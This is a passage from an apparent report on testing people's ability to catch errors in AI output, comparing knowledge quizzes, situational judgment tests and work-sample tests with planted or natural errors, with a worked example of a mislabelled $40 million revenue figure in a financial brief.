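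Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into six groups with similar patterns of scores. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but had lower test scores, and another group of 59 rated themselves low but had near-average scores. An employer who hired on self-ratings would favour the first group over the second. However, the researchers standardised both sets of scores, so an "overestimating" teacher is one who ranks higher among the teachers on self-ratings than on the test, not necessarily one who claimed a specific ability they lacked.

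The researchers analysed teachers with and without previous AI-literacy learning separately. A pattern of mild overestimation appeared only among those with previous learning, and covered 75 of 186 teachers. The study did not assign teachers to courses at random, so it doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence, but the finding is a reason not to accept a trained person's self-rating in place of a test.

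### From scores to behaviour

The best evidence that a knowledge test predicts what people do with AI comes from GLAT, but the participants' task was not to catch errors. Jin and colleagues recruited 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds. The students studied charts of how nurses had divided their time and attention in a simulation, wrote a short account of what had happened and answered six questions. They did this once alone and once with a chatbot and new data.

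Jin and colleagues then predicted students' scores on the chatbot-assisted task from their GLAT scores, self-rated skill with ChatGPT, ability to read charts, and scores without the chatbot. With the other predictors held constant, students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the assisted task. Self-rated skill had a slightly negative relationship with the assisted score, which chance could explain. These results support testing people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it.

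The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.43 for the relationship, so the true value could be close to zero or large enough to be quite useful. The four predictors together explained 32% of the variation in scores. General reasoning ability or practice with multiple-choice questions might raise both scores, so the result doesn't show that teaching someone the content of GLAT would improve their work.

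The larger problem for reviewers is that the study didn't score whether students noticed when the chatbot was wrong. Jin and colleagues designed the chatbot to retrieve relevant information and make fewer mistakes, so a student could do well by asking good questions and believing the answers. With a less accurate chatbot, the same habit would let errors through.

Anand and Idan found that prior knowledge did not predict who gained most from AI. After the first exam, some students studied language models for three days with ChatGPT, and others studied without any language model. Those with ChatGPT did better on average. Students who were better at prompting an AI and filtering its answers gained more from it, but students with higher scores on the first exam did not gain detectably more. This would be a strong argument against knowledge tests if it were clear how the researchers measured skill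 with AI. They list it among the things students rated themselves on, but elsewhere say they inferred it from behaviour. They also measured the gains with another multiple-choice exam, not by having students review AI output.

The Navy programme used tasks closer to real work. Bogart and colleagues revised their AI-literacy test and gave it to 13 trainees before and after a course. The trainees improved on short quizzes about the course material, but their AI-literacy scores showed no clear improvement. In a competition afterwards, AI-literacy scores correlated .51 with performance at assembling a set of images to train an AI system, .43 with performance at training an image-recognition model and .24 with performance at explaining their reasoning in writing. These correlations come from only ten people, so even the .51 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a very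 strong positive one.

One questionnaire is linked to error catching. Lau and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-question scale of critical thinking in AI use, in six studies with 1,341 participants in total. It covers verification, reflection and motivation to understand. Verí reports that people with higher scores verified information more often and in more varied ways and, in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool, judged more accurately whether claims were true.

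This self-report scale may have worked because people can report a habit more easily than they can judge an ability. They may know whether they usually look up a source even if they have no idea how many errors they miss. Verí's review doesn't give the size of the effect, so it isn't clear how well the scale would separate good fact-checkers from bad ones. Candidates could also easily fake their answers in a hiring test by saying that they always verify. An employer could more safely use the scale in an anonymous survey to find out whether a team has stopped checking.

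### What the physician trial can show

Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed an AI training course. They assigned the planted errors at random, so the 14-point difference in diagnostic scores is evidence of how wrong advice affects physicians with this training. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure the effect of the course.

The trial's result is consistent with the course having protected physicians from wrong advice, made no difference, or done harm. Trained physicians lost 14 points when they received wrong advice. If untrained physicians would have lost 25, the course prevented 11 points of damage. If they would also have lost 14, it gave no protection. If they would have lost only 5, it made things worse, perhaps by encouraging physicians to rely on ChatGPT.

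To measure how much training helps physicians resist errors, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without planted errors. They would subtract the drop in performance that the errors caused among trained physicians from the drop among untrained ones. The result would be only an average effect for the course. To find out whether a knowledge test identifies the physicians who resist bad advice, researchers would have to compare each physician's test score with how that physician handled the errors.

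### The case for testing knowledge

Knowledge tests still have advantages in speed and reliability. Half the participants finished the 51 questions of AICOS in under 22 minutes, and a computer can score them. If an experienced reviewer needs ten minutes to check one brief properly, a test of the same length has room for only two briefs. That test would be far less reliable than a quiz with an alpha of 0.83, although the quiz would measure knowledge of AI rather than the ability to catch its errors.

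A quiz can also cover errors that are too rare to sample. Suppose an AI system attributes one company's figures to another company with a similar name in 1 of every 1,000 briefs. A tester who collects 200 real briefs has only an 18% chance of getting at least one such error, and would need about 3,000 briefs for a 95% chance. The tester could plant the error instead, but a test has room for only a few planted errors, while a quiz can ask about dozens of rare errors in one sitting.

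Quiz answers can also help explain why a reviewer approved the $40 million brief. A reviewer who thinks searching for "40" is a sufficient check needs to learn a better one. If the reviewer picked the right check on the quiz but didn't use it on the brief, the cause may be haste or too much trust in the AI, and another lesson about reporting periods is unlikely to help.

These advantages shrink if people can pass by memorising terms. Verí warns that vocabulary questions are easy to coach and game. Testers can make memorising less useful by writing new questions regularly and asking people to apply a rule to an unfamiliar document.

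The subject of the quiz also matters. Personnel psychologists have long used job-knowledge tests to predict performance, but those tests cover the job itself. For someone who reviews financial briefs, that means financial reporting as much as AI. In Jin and colleagues' study, the ability to read charts was somewhat more strongly related to the assisted score than GLAT was (0.32 against 0.22), although the difference could easily be chance. Among the programmers who worked with a coding agent, those with more Python skill fixed more hidden defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer with room for only ten questions might do better to devote most of them to reading a Form 10-Q, including what the "six months ended" column contains.

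## Situational judgment tests

A reviewer may know what the "six months ended" column contains and still have to decide what to do when the brief is due in ten minutes and a manager is waiting. Situational judgment tests (SJTs) present decisions like this one, and a computer can score the tests as quickly as a quiz.

### Writing and scoring an item

Test developers often start by collecting critical incidents, examples of especially effective or ineffective behaviour that people familiar with the job have seen. For reviewers of AI output, one incident might be a colleague approving a brief to meet a deadline and learning the next day that a figure was wrong. As Lievens and Motowidlo (2015) explain in *Situational Judgment Tests*, developers turn such incidents into short descriptions with several possible responses. Experts in the job then rate how effective each response would be, and their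 average ratings become the scoring key.

QIC-WD's *Situational Judgment Tests*, a hiring guide for public agencies, says an SJT for applicants should leave out anything they will learn in training or on the job. For example, a firm that teaches every new reviewer its escalation procedure has no reason to reject applicants who don't know it.

An item about the brief with the wrong period might read:

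*You review AI-drafted briefs on listed companies. It is 4:50 p.m., and your manager has promised a client a brief by 5:00. The brief gives second-quarter revenue as $40 million. You remember that the company took in $19 million in the first quarter, so the figure seems high. Your manager asks you to approve the brief. What should you do?*

Suppose that experts rate the four options from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (very effective), with these made-up averages:

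| Option | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| A. Approve the brief and check the figure tomorrow, in case the client needs a correction. | 1.8 |
| B. Check the figure against the three-month column in the filing, and warn your manager that the brief may be late. | 4.6 |
| C. Search the filing for "40" and approve the brief if the number appears. | 2.2 |
| D. Reject the whole brief and ask for a new draft, without checking the figure. | 2.8 |

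The best answer is B, and the simplest scoring rule gives one point for choosing it. Under another rule, people pick both the best and the worst option, and their score is the experts' rating of their "best" choice minus the experts' rating of their "worst" one. Someone who names B as best and A as worst gets 4.6 − 1.8 = 2.8 points. Someone who names B and D gets 1.8, and someone who names C and D gets −0.6. The first two would get the same score under the simpler rule, although only the first sees that approving the brief unchecked is the worst choice.

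A tester can also ask people to rate every option and then correlate their ratings with the experts' across the whole test. How generous people are overall doesn't affect this score, so someone who rates every option one point higher than the experts do still gets a perfect score.

All these rules depend on the experts' opinions, because no document shows whether rejecting the brief is better than searching it for "40". The filing shows only whether $40 million is the right figure. A compliance officer might rate option D well above 2.8, and an editor with a daily deadline might rate it well below.

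### Starting after the suspicion

This item can't show whether someone would notice the wrong figure, because the description already says that the figure seems high. Deleting that hint would help only a little, because the description would still mention a single figure and two of the options would still involve checking it. In a real brief, the same figure might appear among fifty others, with nothing to suggest that it needs checking.

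SJTs for other jobs have the same limitation. *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?*, by Krumm, Lievens and colleagues, reproduces an item from the Pilot Judgment Inventory about a night flight with a child patient on board. In the item, the pilot notices that the battery is discharging and "correctly deduce[s]" that the alternator has failed. The test taker only has to choose where to land, so a pilot who would never have looked at the gauge can get full marks.

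The item about the brief covers only two steps of a review, the choice of a check and the final action. Choosing a check is also easier than in real work because the good check is on the list, as it is in the quiz question about the same brief. Many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who made only generic checks might have recognised the right test in a list of four.

### "Should" and "would"

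The item's question is "What should you do?", which psychologists call a knowledge instruction. A behavioural tendency instruction would be "What would you do?"

In a 2007 meta-analysis of SJTs, McDaniel and colleagues found that scores predicted job performance about equally well whether the test asked what people should do or what they would do, with an average correlation of .26 after statistical corrections. But the wording did affect what the tests measured. Scores from "should" questions correlated more strongly with cognitive ability, and scores from "would" questions with personality. "Should" questions therefore test reviewers' reasoning more than "would" questions do, along with their knowledge of the job.

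"Would" questions are also easier to fake. An applicant who would approve the brief, but knows that option B is the better answer, can choose B anyway. The same applicant can honestly choose B when the question is what a reviewer should do. According to Lievens and Motowidlo, most of the research behind the pooled estimates tested people already in the job, who have less reason to fake than applicants.

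*The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009) reports a high-stakes experiment in which 2,184 candidates for medical college randomly received either the "would" or the "should" instruction for the same test. Average scores did not differ meaningfully, unlike in earlier studies where little depended on the result. Candidates who wanted a place may have answered "would" questions as if they were "should" questions. The two versions predicted later performance equally well, but the "should" version correlated more strongly with cognitive ability, so the candidates can't all have treated the questions as identical.

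For a certificate, this favours "should" questions. A good score is evidence that the person knows what to do, and the issuer doesn't have to rely on candidates being honest about their habits. "Would" questions may be more useful in an anonymous survey of a team. If nearly everyone knows that a doubtful brief should wait but half say they would send it, the team has a problem with deadlines or with its manager, and more teaching is unlikely to solve it.

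### Answering without the situation

Krumm and colleagues tested whether people need the situation descriptions in an SJT. They randomly assigned 436 students and working people to take a widely used teamwork test with or without the descriptions. The test had 35 items with four options each. People who saw only the options had to pick the most effective response, or the one they would choose.

People who answered without seeing the situation descriptions still got an average of 17.67 items right, compared with 20.64 for people who read them. Guessing would give 8.75, so the group without descriptions scored about three quarters as far above chance as the group with them.

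The second experiment used 30 items and 552 pilots. Ten items came from the Pilot Judgment Inventory, ten from the teamwork test and ten from a test of integrity at work. Pilots averaged 19.68 with the situations and 16.52 without them. Guessing would give 7.5, so about three quarters of the score above chance again remained when the situations were removed.

Krumm and colleagues conclude that the description made no significant difference for 43% to 71% of the items, depending on the experiment and on how strictly they corrected for testing many items at once. The experiments could have missed small benefits, so the description may still have helped with some of these items. But the lower end of the range is probably too low. They counted several items as depending on the situation because the two groups' results differed, even though people did better on those items *without* the description.

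The researchers had expected pilots to need the situation description more for flying decisions than for teamwork or integrity. Before the strict correction, seven of the ten flying items gave different results with and without the description, compared with five of ten in each of the other tests. But pilots did better without the description on three of those seven, so it helped on only four flying items, slightly fewer than in either of the other tests.

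The one exception was that items were harder without the situation when they concerned job knowledge and the correct response was specific to the circumstances rather than generally sensible. This result makes sense, although it is tentative because it depends on how experts classified ten flying items. A pilot can't choose between two airports without knowing where the plane is, but can guess that involving the team is usually better than ignoring it.

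The item about the $40 million brief fails the same test. With the description covered up, option B still looks best because it combines a specific check with a warning to the manager. A better item would have options that are right in some situations and wrong in others. For example, a tester could write two items with the same options, including "match the figure to the three-month column" and "match the figure to the six-month column". The brief would give revenue for the second quarter in one item and for the year so far in the other. Someone who hadn't read the description couldn't tell which column was right.

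Testers can also give their items to people who have never done the job. Krumm and colleagues gave the ten flying items to 190 people with no experience as pilots, who averaged 5.3 correct answers, compared with 6.1 for the pilots. If people who have never opened a Form 10-Q score nearly as well as experienced reviewers of financial briefs, the test probably measures common sense more than reviewing skill.

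SJT scores are not very consistent either. In the first experiment, the reliability of the teamwork test was only about .50, based on comparing people's scores on two halves of the items. The standard deviation was about 4 points, so the typical error in one person's score was nearly 3 points out of 35. Items that cover different skills can lower this kind of reliability even if people would get similar scores a month later. Still, an employer should be reluctant to refuse someone a certificate over one or two points.

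### Knowing how to behave in general

Motowidlo, who helped revive SJTs in 1990, and Lievens explain these results by proposing that people answer SJT items with two kinds of knowledge. One kind is learned on the job, such as which filings a firm's clients care about most. The other is general domain knowledge about which kinds of behaviour tend to work, such as being helpful to a distressed customer. People pick this up from parents, school and their own dispositions, long before they apply for a particular job.

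Part of this knowledge consists of what Motowidlo calls implicit trait policies. A person who believes that agreeable behaviour is effective will rate the agreeable options in an SJT higher, usually without thinking about agreeableness itself. If agreeable behaviour does improve performance in the job, this person scores higher.

A third study by Krumm and colleagues fits this account. Forty people thought aloud while answering teamwork items without the descriptions. They chose the right answer 60% of the time when they relied on general ideas about what is practical, effective, fair or motivating, and 36% of the time when they didn't. Comparing the options made no clear difference.

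A test that people can answer without reading the situation can still be useful, because general knowledge can predict performance. Lievens and Motowidlo cite a study that split SJT scores into two parts, one mostly reflecting general knowledge and the other mostly job-specific knowledge. Both predicted job performance about equally well. They also cite a test of whether medical students know the value of helpful behaviour. Scores correlated .22 with clinical performance in primary care and only .04 with verbal reasoning. By the bell-curve calculation used for other tests, a correlation of .22 means that about 57% of the people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on clinical performance.

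The account suggests a problem for tests of reviewers, however. Lievens and Motowidlo recommend writing options that are either effective and high in the relevant trait or ineffective and low in it. The trait might be helpfulness for a medical student, but for a reviewer it would presumably be something like caution. A test built this way would give full marks to a person who always chooses the most cautious option, even though that person might delay every sound brief on the job. Such a test would measure response bias but not the ability to tell flawed work from sound work.

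A tester can keep the most cautious option from always being right by including situations in which the reviewer should approve the work. For example, a reviewer might have matched every figure to the right column when a colleague says the brief "feels off" but can't say why. If the experts agree that one more look at the colleague's concern is reasonable but a two-day delay is not, the most cautious option is wrong.

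### Escalating, disagreeing and stopping work

SJTs suit the parts of oversight in which the reviewer already knows about a possible problem and has to decide what to do. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, some people came to doubt the AI agent without help but looked no further, so an item that states the doubt and asks what to do next would be a reasonable test of that decision.

One such decision is whether to escalate a question. A reviewer might doubt that a company has classified a one-off payment correctly but lack the accounting knowledge to check. The options could be to approve the brief with a note, ask the AI system again, refer the question to an accountant or reject the brief. A tester could vary the stakes and the time left to see whether the reviewer refers the right questions.

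Situational judgment tests (SJTs) can also cover disagreeing with a superior. For example, a manager might say that a $40 million figure "came straight from the filing", which is true but doesn't settle whether it covers the right period. Most existing SJTs concern dealings with other people, and only about 3% concern strictly technical matters, according to Lievens and Motowidlo. Developers therefore have far more experience writing items about difficult managers than about income statements.

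SJTs can also cover decisions about whether to stop work under time pressure. Suppose an AI agent is halfway through updating 400 customer accounts when its overseer learns that the price list is out of date. The overseer could let it finish, restrict it to accounts that the change doesn't affect, stop it and restore the earlier records, or call someone with more authority. Verí lists this kind of choice among the decisions that supervisors of AI agents have to make, along with giving an agent no more access than it needs and recognising when new evidence has made an approved plan unsound. Results from aviation are somewhat encouraging, since pilots who scored higher on the Pilot Judgment Inventory had experienced fewer hazardous flight events.

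Candidates risk nothing by giving the right answer on a situational judgment test (SJT). At work, telling a manager that the brief will be late may lead to an argument, so someone who knows they should do it may stay silent. An SJT can identify people who don't know that they should speak up, but it is much weaker evidence about who would actually do so.

### Video, documents and an open question

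Some SJTs come closer to testing actual performance. A video can show an impatient manager instead of describing one, and Lievens and Motowidlo report that video SJTs tend to predict performance better than written ones. Krumm and colleagues used only written tests, so people may rely more on the situation when they can see faces and hear voices. For a reviewer, video would mainly make the social pressure more realistic and would do little to make the brief harder to check.

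Another change is to ask people what they think is going on before asking what to do. Rockstuhl and colleagues (2015) did this in a video test about working with people from other cultures. Participants described in their own words what the people in each scene were thinking and feeling, and how they would respond. These interpretations helped predict performance beyond what the responses alone predicted.

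Wang, Oostrom and Schollaert (2023) reported a similar finding in *The importance of situation evaluation and the ability to identify criteria*, after adding a measure of how people interpret a situation to an SJT about cooperativeness. In a sample that included 154 employees, this measure helped predict supervisors' ratings of task performance and colleagues' ratings of interpersonal performance. In a further study with 266 people, the results were similar whether participants interpreted the situation before or after judging the responses.

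A tester could adapt this idea by putting documents in the item. On the first screen, the reviewer would see the brief and the relevant pages of the filing, with the question "What, if anything, needs attention before this brief goes out?" On the next screen, the tester would reveal that the revenue figure covers six months and ask how to handle the manager and the deadline. The reviewer could not go back, so the second question could not give away the answer to the first. Some briefs would have to be correct, or people would soon learn that every brief contains an error.

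The tester should report the two scores separately. The first comes from finding an error in a real document, which makes that screen a short work-sample test, while the second is an ordinary SJT score. The results of Rockstuhl and of Wang may not carry over to the work-sample screen, because those studies asked people to interpret social situations, and judging a colleague's mood is a different skill from reading a column heading.

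### Existing tests of AI oversight

Verí's review found no SJT with published evidence that its scores identify good overseers of AI. The review covers 24 publications and work available up to August 2026, and none of the tests in it covers the full set of decisions involved in supervising an AI agent. Verí proposes scenarios for such a test but says they still need validation. The search was targeted, not exhaustive, so it could have missed a test, especially one that a company keeps private.

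*Measure what Matters* (2025) uses SJTs to evaluate AI systems, not the people who oversee them, but it is relevant to anyone who wants AI to help produce test items. The researchers used a language model to rate the quality of artificially generated SJTs and compared its ratings with those of a psychologist and a patrol officer. Agreement was substantial on average but no better than chance on some criteria.

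Bogart and colleagues wrote the closest existing test for the competition at the end of a US Navy training programme they studied. Its multiple-choice questions covered scenarios such as aircraft maintenance and base security. Scores correlated well with performance on some of the practical tasks, and the researchers considered the test a better measure of applied AI literacy than their general tests. However, only a handful of people competed, and the question writers were experts on AI, not on naval work.

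The published sample item also differs from an SJT of oversight. In it, an AI model predicts failures in aircraft landing gear, and the person checking it discovers that many of the engineers' maintenance reports are vague. The question is how this affects the model, not what the person should do. As in the item about the brief, the description already identifies the problem. The correct answer is that the model "may struggle" to learn because its training data has inconsistent labels. In the other three options, the model will be fine, so a test-taker could probably choose the right one without reading the scenario.

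## Work-sample tests: building a set of outputs with known errors

To build a work-sample test from documents like the $40 million brief, the tester needs outputs that resemble the ones people review on the job, and has to know which ones contain errors and where those errors are.

### Sampling the work and listing its errors

The tester starts by drawing real tasks at random from recent work. A firm that reviews financial briefs would collect AI drafts as reviewers first saw them, along with the filings behind them. The signed-off versions are less useful because reviewers have already removed the errors they caught. Asking colleagues for memorable mistakes is a poor substitute for random sampling, since people probably remember an invented lawsuit better than a wrong column heading.

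The tester then lists the types of error in the sample and estimates how often each occurs and how much harm it does. Common errors may be fairly harmless, so a test that copied only the frequencies might consist mostly of minor errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study of 100 hospital stays, AI-written narratives were more likely to contain errors than physicians' narratives, but the AI narratives' overall harm scores were low.

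The mix of error types can also decide the result. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in a paediatric emergency department, where clinicians reviewed 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). "RA", for example, can mean "room air" or "rheumatoid arthritis", and either expansion may read smoothly. These errors occurred naturally in live work, although 22 of each type from one hospital is a small sample. None of the discrepancies in the final records was rated as seriously consequential.

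A tester who used only unsupported additions would conclude that these clinicians catch four errors in five, and one who used only abbreviations would conclude that they miss most of them. The solution is to calculate a catch rate for each type and weight it by that type's share of errors in real work:

overall catch rate = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

where *w* is the share and *c* the catch rate. In the trial the two types were equally common, which gives 55%. In a department where abbreviations made up 80% of the errors, the same clinicians would catch 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 82%, or 38%. With this formula, the tester can include more of the rare, harmful errors than their frequency would justify and still estimate performance on the ordinary mix.

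The list should include omissions, which testers can easily forget because they leave nothing on the page to collect. When Litvak pooled the results of all the AI review tools, seven of the 100 planted errors were still missed, all of them deletions. A financial brief, for example, might leave out a warning that the auditor doubts the company will survive.

### Natural, planted and selected errors

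The tester needs flawed outputs of each type, as well as correct ones. Flawed outputs can contain natural errors from the sample or planted errors. The tester can also specifically choose errors of either kind that earlier reviewers missed.

| Errors | Realism | Cost | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | High, because both the wording and the mix come from real use | High, because experts must check whole outputs to find a few errors | Moderate, because experts overlook some errors and disagree about others |
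| Planted | Varies with the skill of whoever plants them | Low if software plants them, higher if experts do | High for the planted error, but the rest of the output still needs checking |
| Selected because reviewers missed them | Each error can be realistic, but the mix is unusually hard | High, because people must review everything once before the test exists | Low until someone rechecks it, because a mislabelled item looks like a miss |

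Because Biro and colleagues planted the errors in their patient-message study, they could score each physician's edits directly. According to PcMED Project, each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. In the discharge trial, by contrast, someone first had to find the errors by comparing the drafts with the patients' records, so the results omit any error that this comparison missed.

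Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, which would weaken a test that relies on them. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two by having 12 AI models review code in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug made by an AI code generator, and a version with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The models saw one version at a time and judged whether it met the specification.

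Twelve models each reviewed 42 designs, which gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. The models missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve missed more real bugs than planted ones. They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both comparisons, so the difference isn't explained by models being more willing to reject code in one of them. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to catch because they are inside code that a model generated to look right, while a planted bug changes one visible symbol.

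A limited search found no study that makes this comparison with human reviewers. People might show a different pattern, since someone who skims can overlook a single swapped symbol that a model processes like any other. Mahmud's planted bugs were also the simplest kind, each made by one automatic change to correct code. The result is a good reason to distrust errors planted this way, but it doesn't show that a skilled person can't plant a convincing one.

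The wording of planted text can also give it away. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had AI models insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 research papers and asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters thought only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but 34% did not flow from the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might stop at such a sentence because it reads oddly, without knowing what is wrong with it. A tester can check for this by showing a few people the brief but not the filing. If they pick out the planted figure more often than they would by guessing, and the brief doesn't contradict itself, the wording is probably helping them.

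Using errors that reviewers missed can make a test harder, and some workplaces already collect such errors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors at NYU Langone edited discharge summaries, and senior physicians then flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that had started as AI drafts. The junior doctors had already missed those inaccuracies. A test built from them would still leave out the errors that both doctors missed, which may be the most important ones.

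For most testers, it makes sense to mix natural and planted errors. Natural errors show what AI mistakes in this job look like, and planted errors modelled on them can add rare or dangerous types that the natural set lacks. The tester should report the two catch rates separately, because a much higher rate for planted errors would suggest that they are too obvious.

### Settling the ground truth

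Even a planted error needs an expert to confirm that it is an error and that the rest of the output is sound. The best worked example is a group of five datasets that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built for research on scalable oversight. The datasets contain long answers to difficult questions, with experts' notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. The researchers used a different procedure for each kind of material, including these four:

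| Material | Source of the flaws | How experts checked them | Set aside as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 319 medical exam questions | Natural errors by GPT-4, mostly on questions it got wrong | Two clinicians answered each question and criticised GPT-4's answer, without seeing the official one | 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer |
| 2,383 sentences about surgery | AI-written arguments for both the right and the wrong answer | Two doctors judged every sentence | 479 sentences that only one of them faulted |
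| 198 advanced science questions | Flaws that AI drafted and experts could rewrite | Specialists, most with PhDs, checked the solutions | 7 questions on which the specialists disagreed with the question's author |
| 650 short Python programs | Bugs planted by GPT-4, kept only if GPT-4 then failed to spot them | Two programmers judged each program, and a lecturer settled 32 disputes | 2 programs whose output depended on the software that ran them |

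The procedures for science and Python are useful models for anyone planting errors. In the science set, the researchers asked specialists for flaws subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet, much as other researchers have planted bugs in code to train AI critics. The specialists changed 165 of the 198 AI-drafted flawed solutions and accepted the other 33 unchanged. Each flawed solution also had to contain a clear first error that other experts would place at the same step. In the Python set, programmers who called a program wrong had to supply an input on which it failed. This is better evidence than an opinion because anyone can run the program on that input. For a financial brief, the equivalent is the page and column of the filing that contradict the figure.

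Expert labels can take a long time to produce. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question in the medical set. If the average was close to that, two clinicians on 319 questions needed about 308 hours in total to produce 222 usable items, or 1.4 clinician hours per item. Checking a revenue figure is much quicker, but a brief may contain fifty claims that each need checking.

Experts are also fallible. The clinicians chose the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time, on questions selected because they were hard for GPT-4. As a baseline, Recchia and colleagues tested how well a single clinician could tell GPT-4's sound answers from its flawed ones on the 222 reliable questions. The clinician recognised 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly rejected 8% of the sound ones, but described the same problem as the annotations in only 34% of the flawed answers. In the conference version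 of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that the best AI model did so in 80% of them, as judged by another AI system. This suggests that most of the annotated flaws were real and that one clinician would have been a poor judge of the ground truth. At least two experts should therefore work independently, with a third to settle disputes.

Setting doubtful items aside makes the score fairer, but it also makes the test less like the job. The two doctors disagreed on about 20% of the surgery sentences, and a reviewer at work would meet such sentences too. A tester could keep a few as separate items on which the right response is to escalate, provided the experts agree that the question is open.

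Correct outputs need as much attention as flawed ones. For the Python programs, Recchia and colleagues collected AI-written arguments that reached the right verdict on each program, but annotators found problems in the reasoning of 323 of the 648. If a tester used arguments like these as correct items, a careful reviewer's objection to the bad reasoning would be scored as a false alarm.

A few wrong labels can distort the results. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of hardware designs and found six in which the "buggy" version was as good as the correct one and had failed its test only because of how the simulator worked. Those six pairs, 5% of the total, accounted for half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

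### Piloting for difficulty

The next step is to give the items to people like the future candidates and calculate the share who catch each error. The people who wrote an item are poor judges of its difficulty because they know where the error is.

A written plan can spread the difficulty of the errors before the pilot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes one for research papers. Each paper has a clean copy and three copies with four planted errors each (one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error). The errors are subtle, clear or blatant, and each type appears once at each level across the three copies. With human reviewers, a tester could give each copy to a different group so that nobody can find the errors by comparing copies. The researchers set the levels separately for each type, so a "subtle" citation error may be easier to catch than a "clear" numerical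 one, and only the pilot can show how the types compare.

An error's distance from a paper's main claims can also affect whether it is caught. Teo and colleagues first planted contradictions in random sentences, and found that some contradicted a main claim and others a minor detail. They then used an AI model to map how each paper's claims and evidence were connected, and planted errors at different distances from the main claims. The AI review systems caught fewer of the distant errors. A test that uses a financial brief should therefore include errors both close to the main claim, such as in the headline revenue figure, and far from it, such as in the interest rate on a small loan.

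If nobody in the pilot catches an error, the tester should recheck the label before treating the item as difficult. In Mahmud's cleaned set, there was only one design that all 12 models failed on, and they failed because its specification didn't match the supposedly correct version. An error that everybody catches may still belong in a certification test, just as a question that everybody answers correctly may belong in a quiz.

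The four flawed drafts in the patient-message study were almost equally difficult. On average, about 13.3 of the 20 physicians missed each draft, and no draft had fewer than 13 misses, so none can have had many more. The set could show that physicians miss many errors, but it had no easy draft to separate weak reviewers from very weak ones.

Small pilots also make some errors look harder than they are. Suppose 100 errors are equally difficult and each of ten pilot reviewers has an even chance of catching each one. About 17 of the errors will get past at least seven reviewers by luck alone. If a tester keeps those 17 as the "hard" set, the next group will catch about half of them. The same problem affects the 22 difficult designs Mahmud selected because at least half of the models got them wrong. Mahmud therefore offers them as a challenge for future models, not as a fair measure of the models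 used to select them. A tester of people should likewise choose hard items with one group and estimate their difficulty with another.

### Setting the time, tools and instructions

Two reviewers' scores are comparable only if both had the same time, tools and instructions, which should match the job as closely as possible. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. A test that allowed 20 minutes per note would measure a different ability, which is what clinicians can find with ample time. According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone added links to the facts in its AI-generated summaries after its study, so a test for its doctors should include those links.

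What the tester says about the AI can also change the results. After the first 149 medical questions, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that the model got only 20% of the questions in this set right. One clinician answered questions both before and after this warning, and their agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58% while their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The warning had no detectable effect on the other clinicians as a group. The researchers did not assign it at random, so practice or easier questions might explain the change in that one clinician's results. Even so, a tester should read everyone the same written instructions.

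A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that labels matter. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's answers with a grade of 5 out of 10, and asked what grade the work deserved. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. For some teachers the list implied a fair grade of 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it implied 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told teachers, at random, that the grade came from either a human colleague or an AI system.

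Each teacher's error was the distance between their final grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off. When the original grade was too harsh, the average error was 1.38 points among teachers who believed a colleague had given it and 1.58 among those who believed an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the error was 0.30 points (22%) larger with the AI label. The 95% confidence interval was 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect could be quite small. When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but that estimate was much less precise.

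The students' work and the wrong grade were identical under both labels, so the label must have affected how much teachers corrected the grade. Teachers in the experiment could easily work out the fair grade, which is rarely the case in real reviews. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure might make people rely more on AI or more on their own judgment.

The test should therefore present the material as reviewers would see it at work. If they know on the job that an AI system drafted the brief, the test should tell them so and show the brief in the same software. Hiding the source might produce a catch rate that they would not reach on the job. The set should also contain errors in both directions, such as revenue that is too low and revenue that is too high, because the label affected corrections of harsh grades but had no detectable effect on corrections of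 lenient ones.

### Keeping items from leaking

A candidate who hears that "the revenue is for six months" can find the error without any skill, so one leak can ruin an item. Published sets such as *FindTheFlaws* and *RTLReviewBench* are good models for writing items, but poor sources of items for a certificate because anyone can download the answers. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that a review system could find the original of an altered paper online and compare the two. A candidate with a web browser could do the same, so it is safer to plant errors in unpublished drafts.

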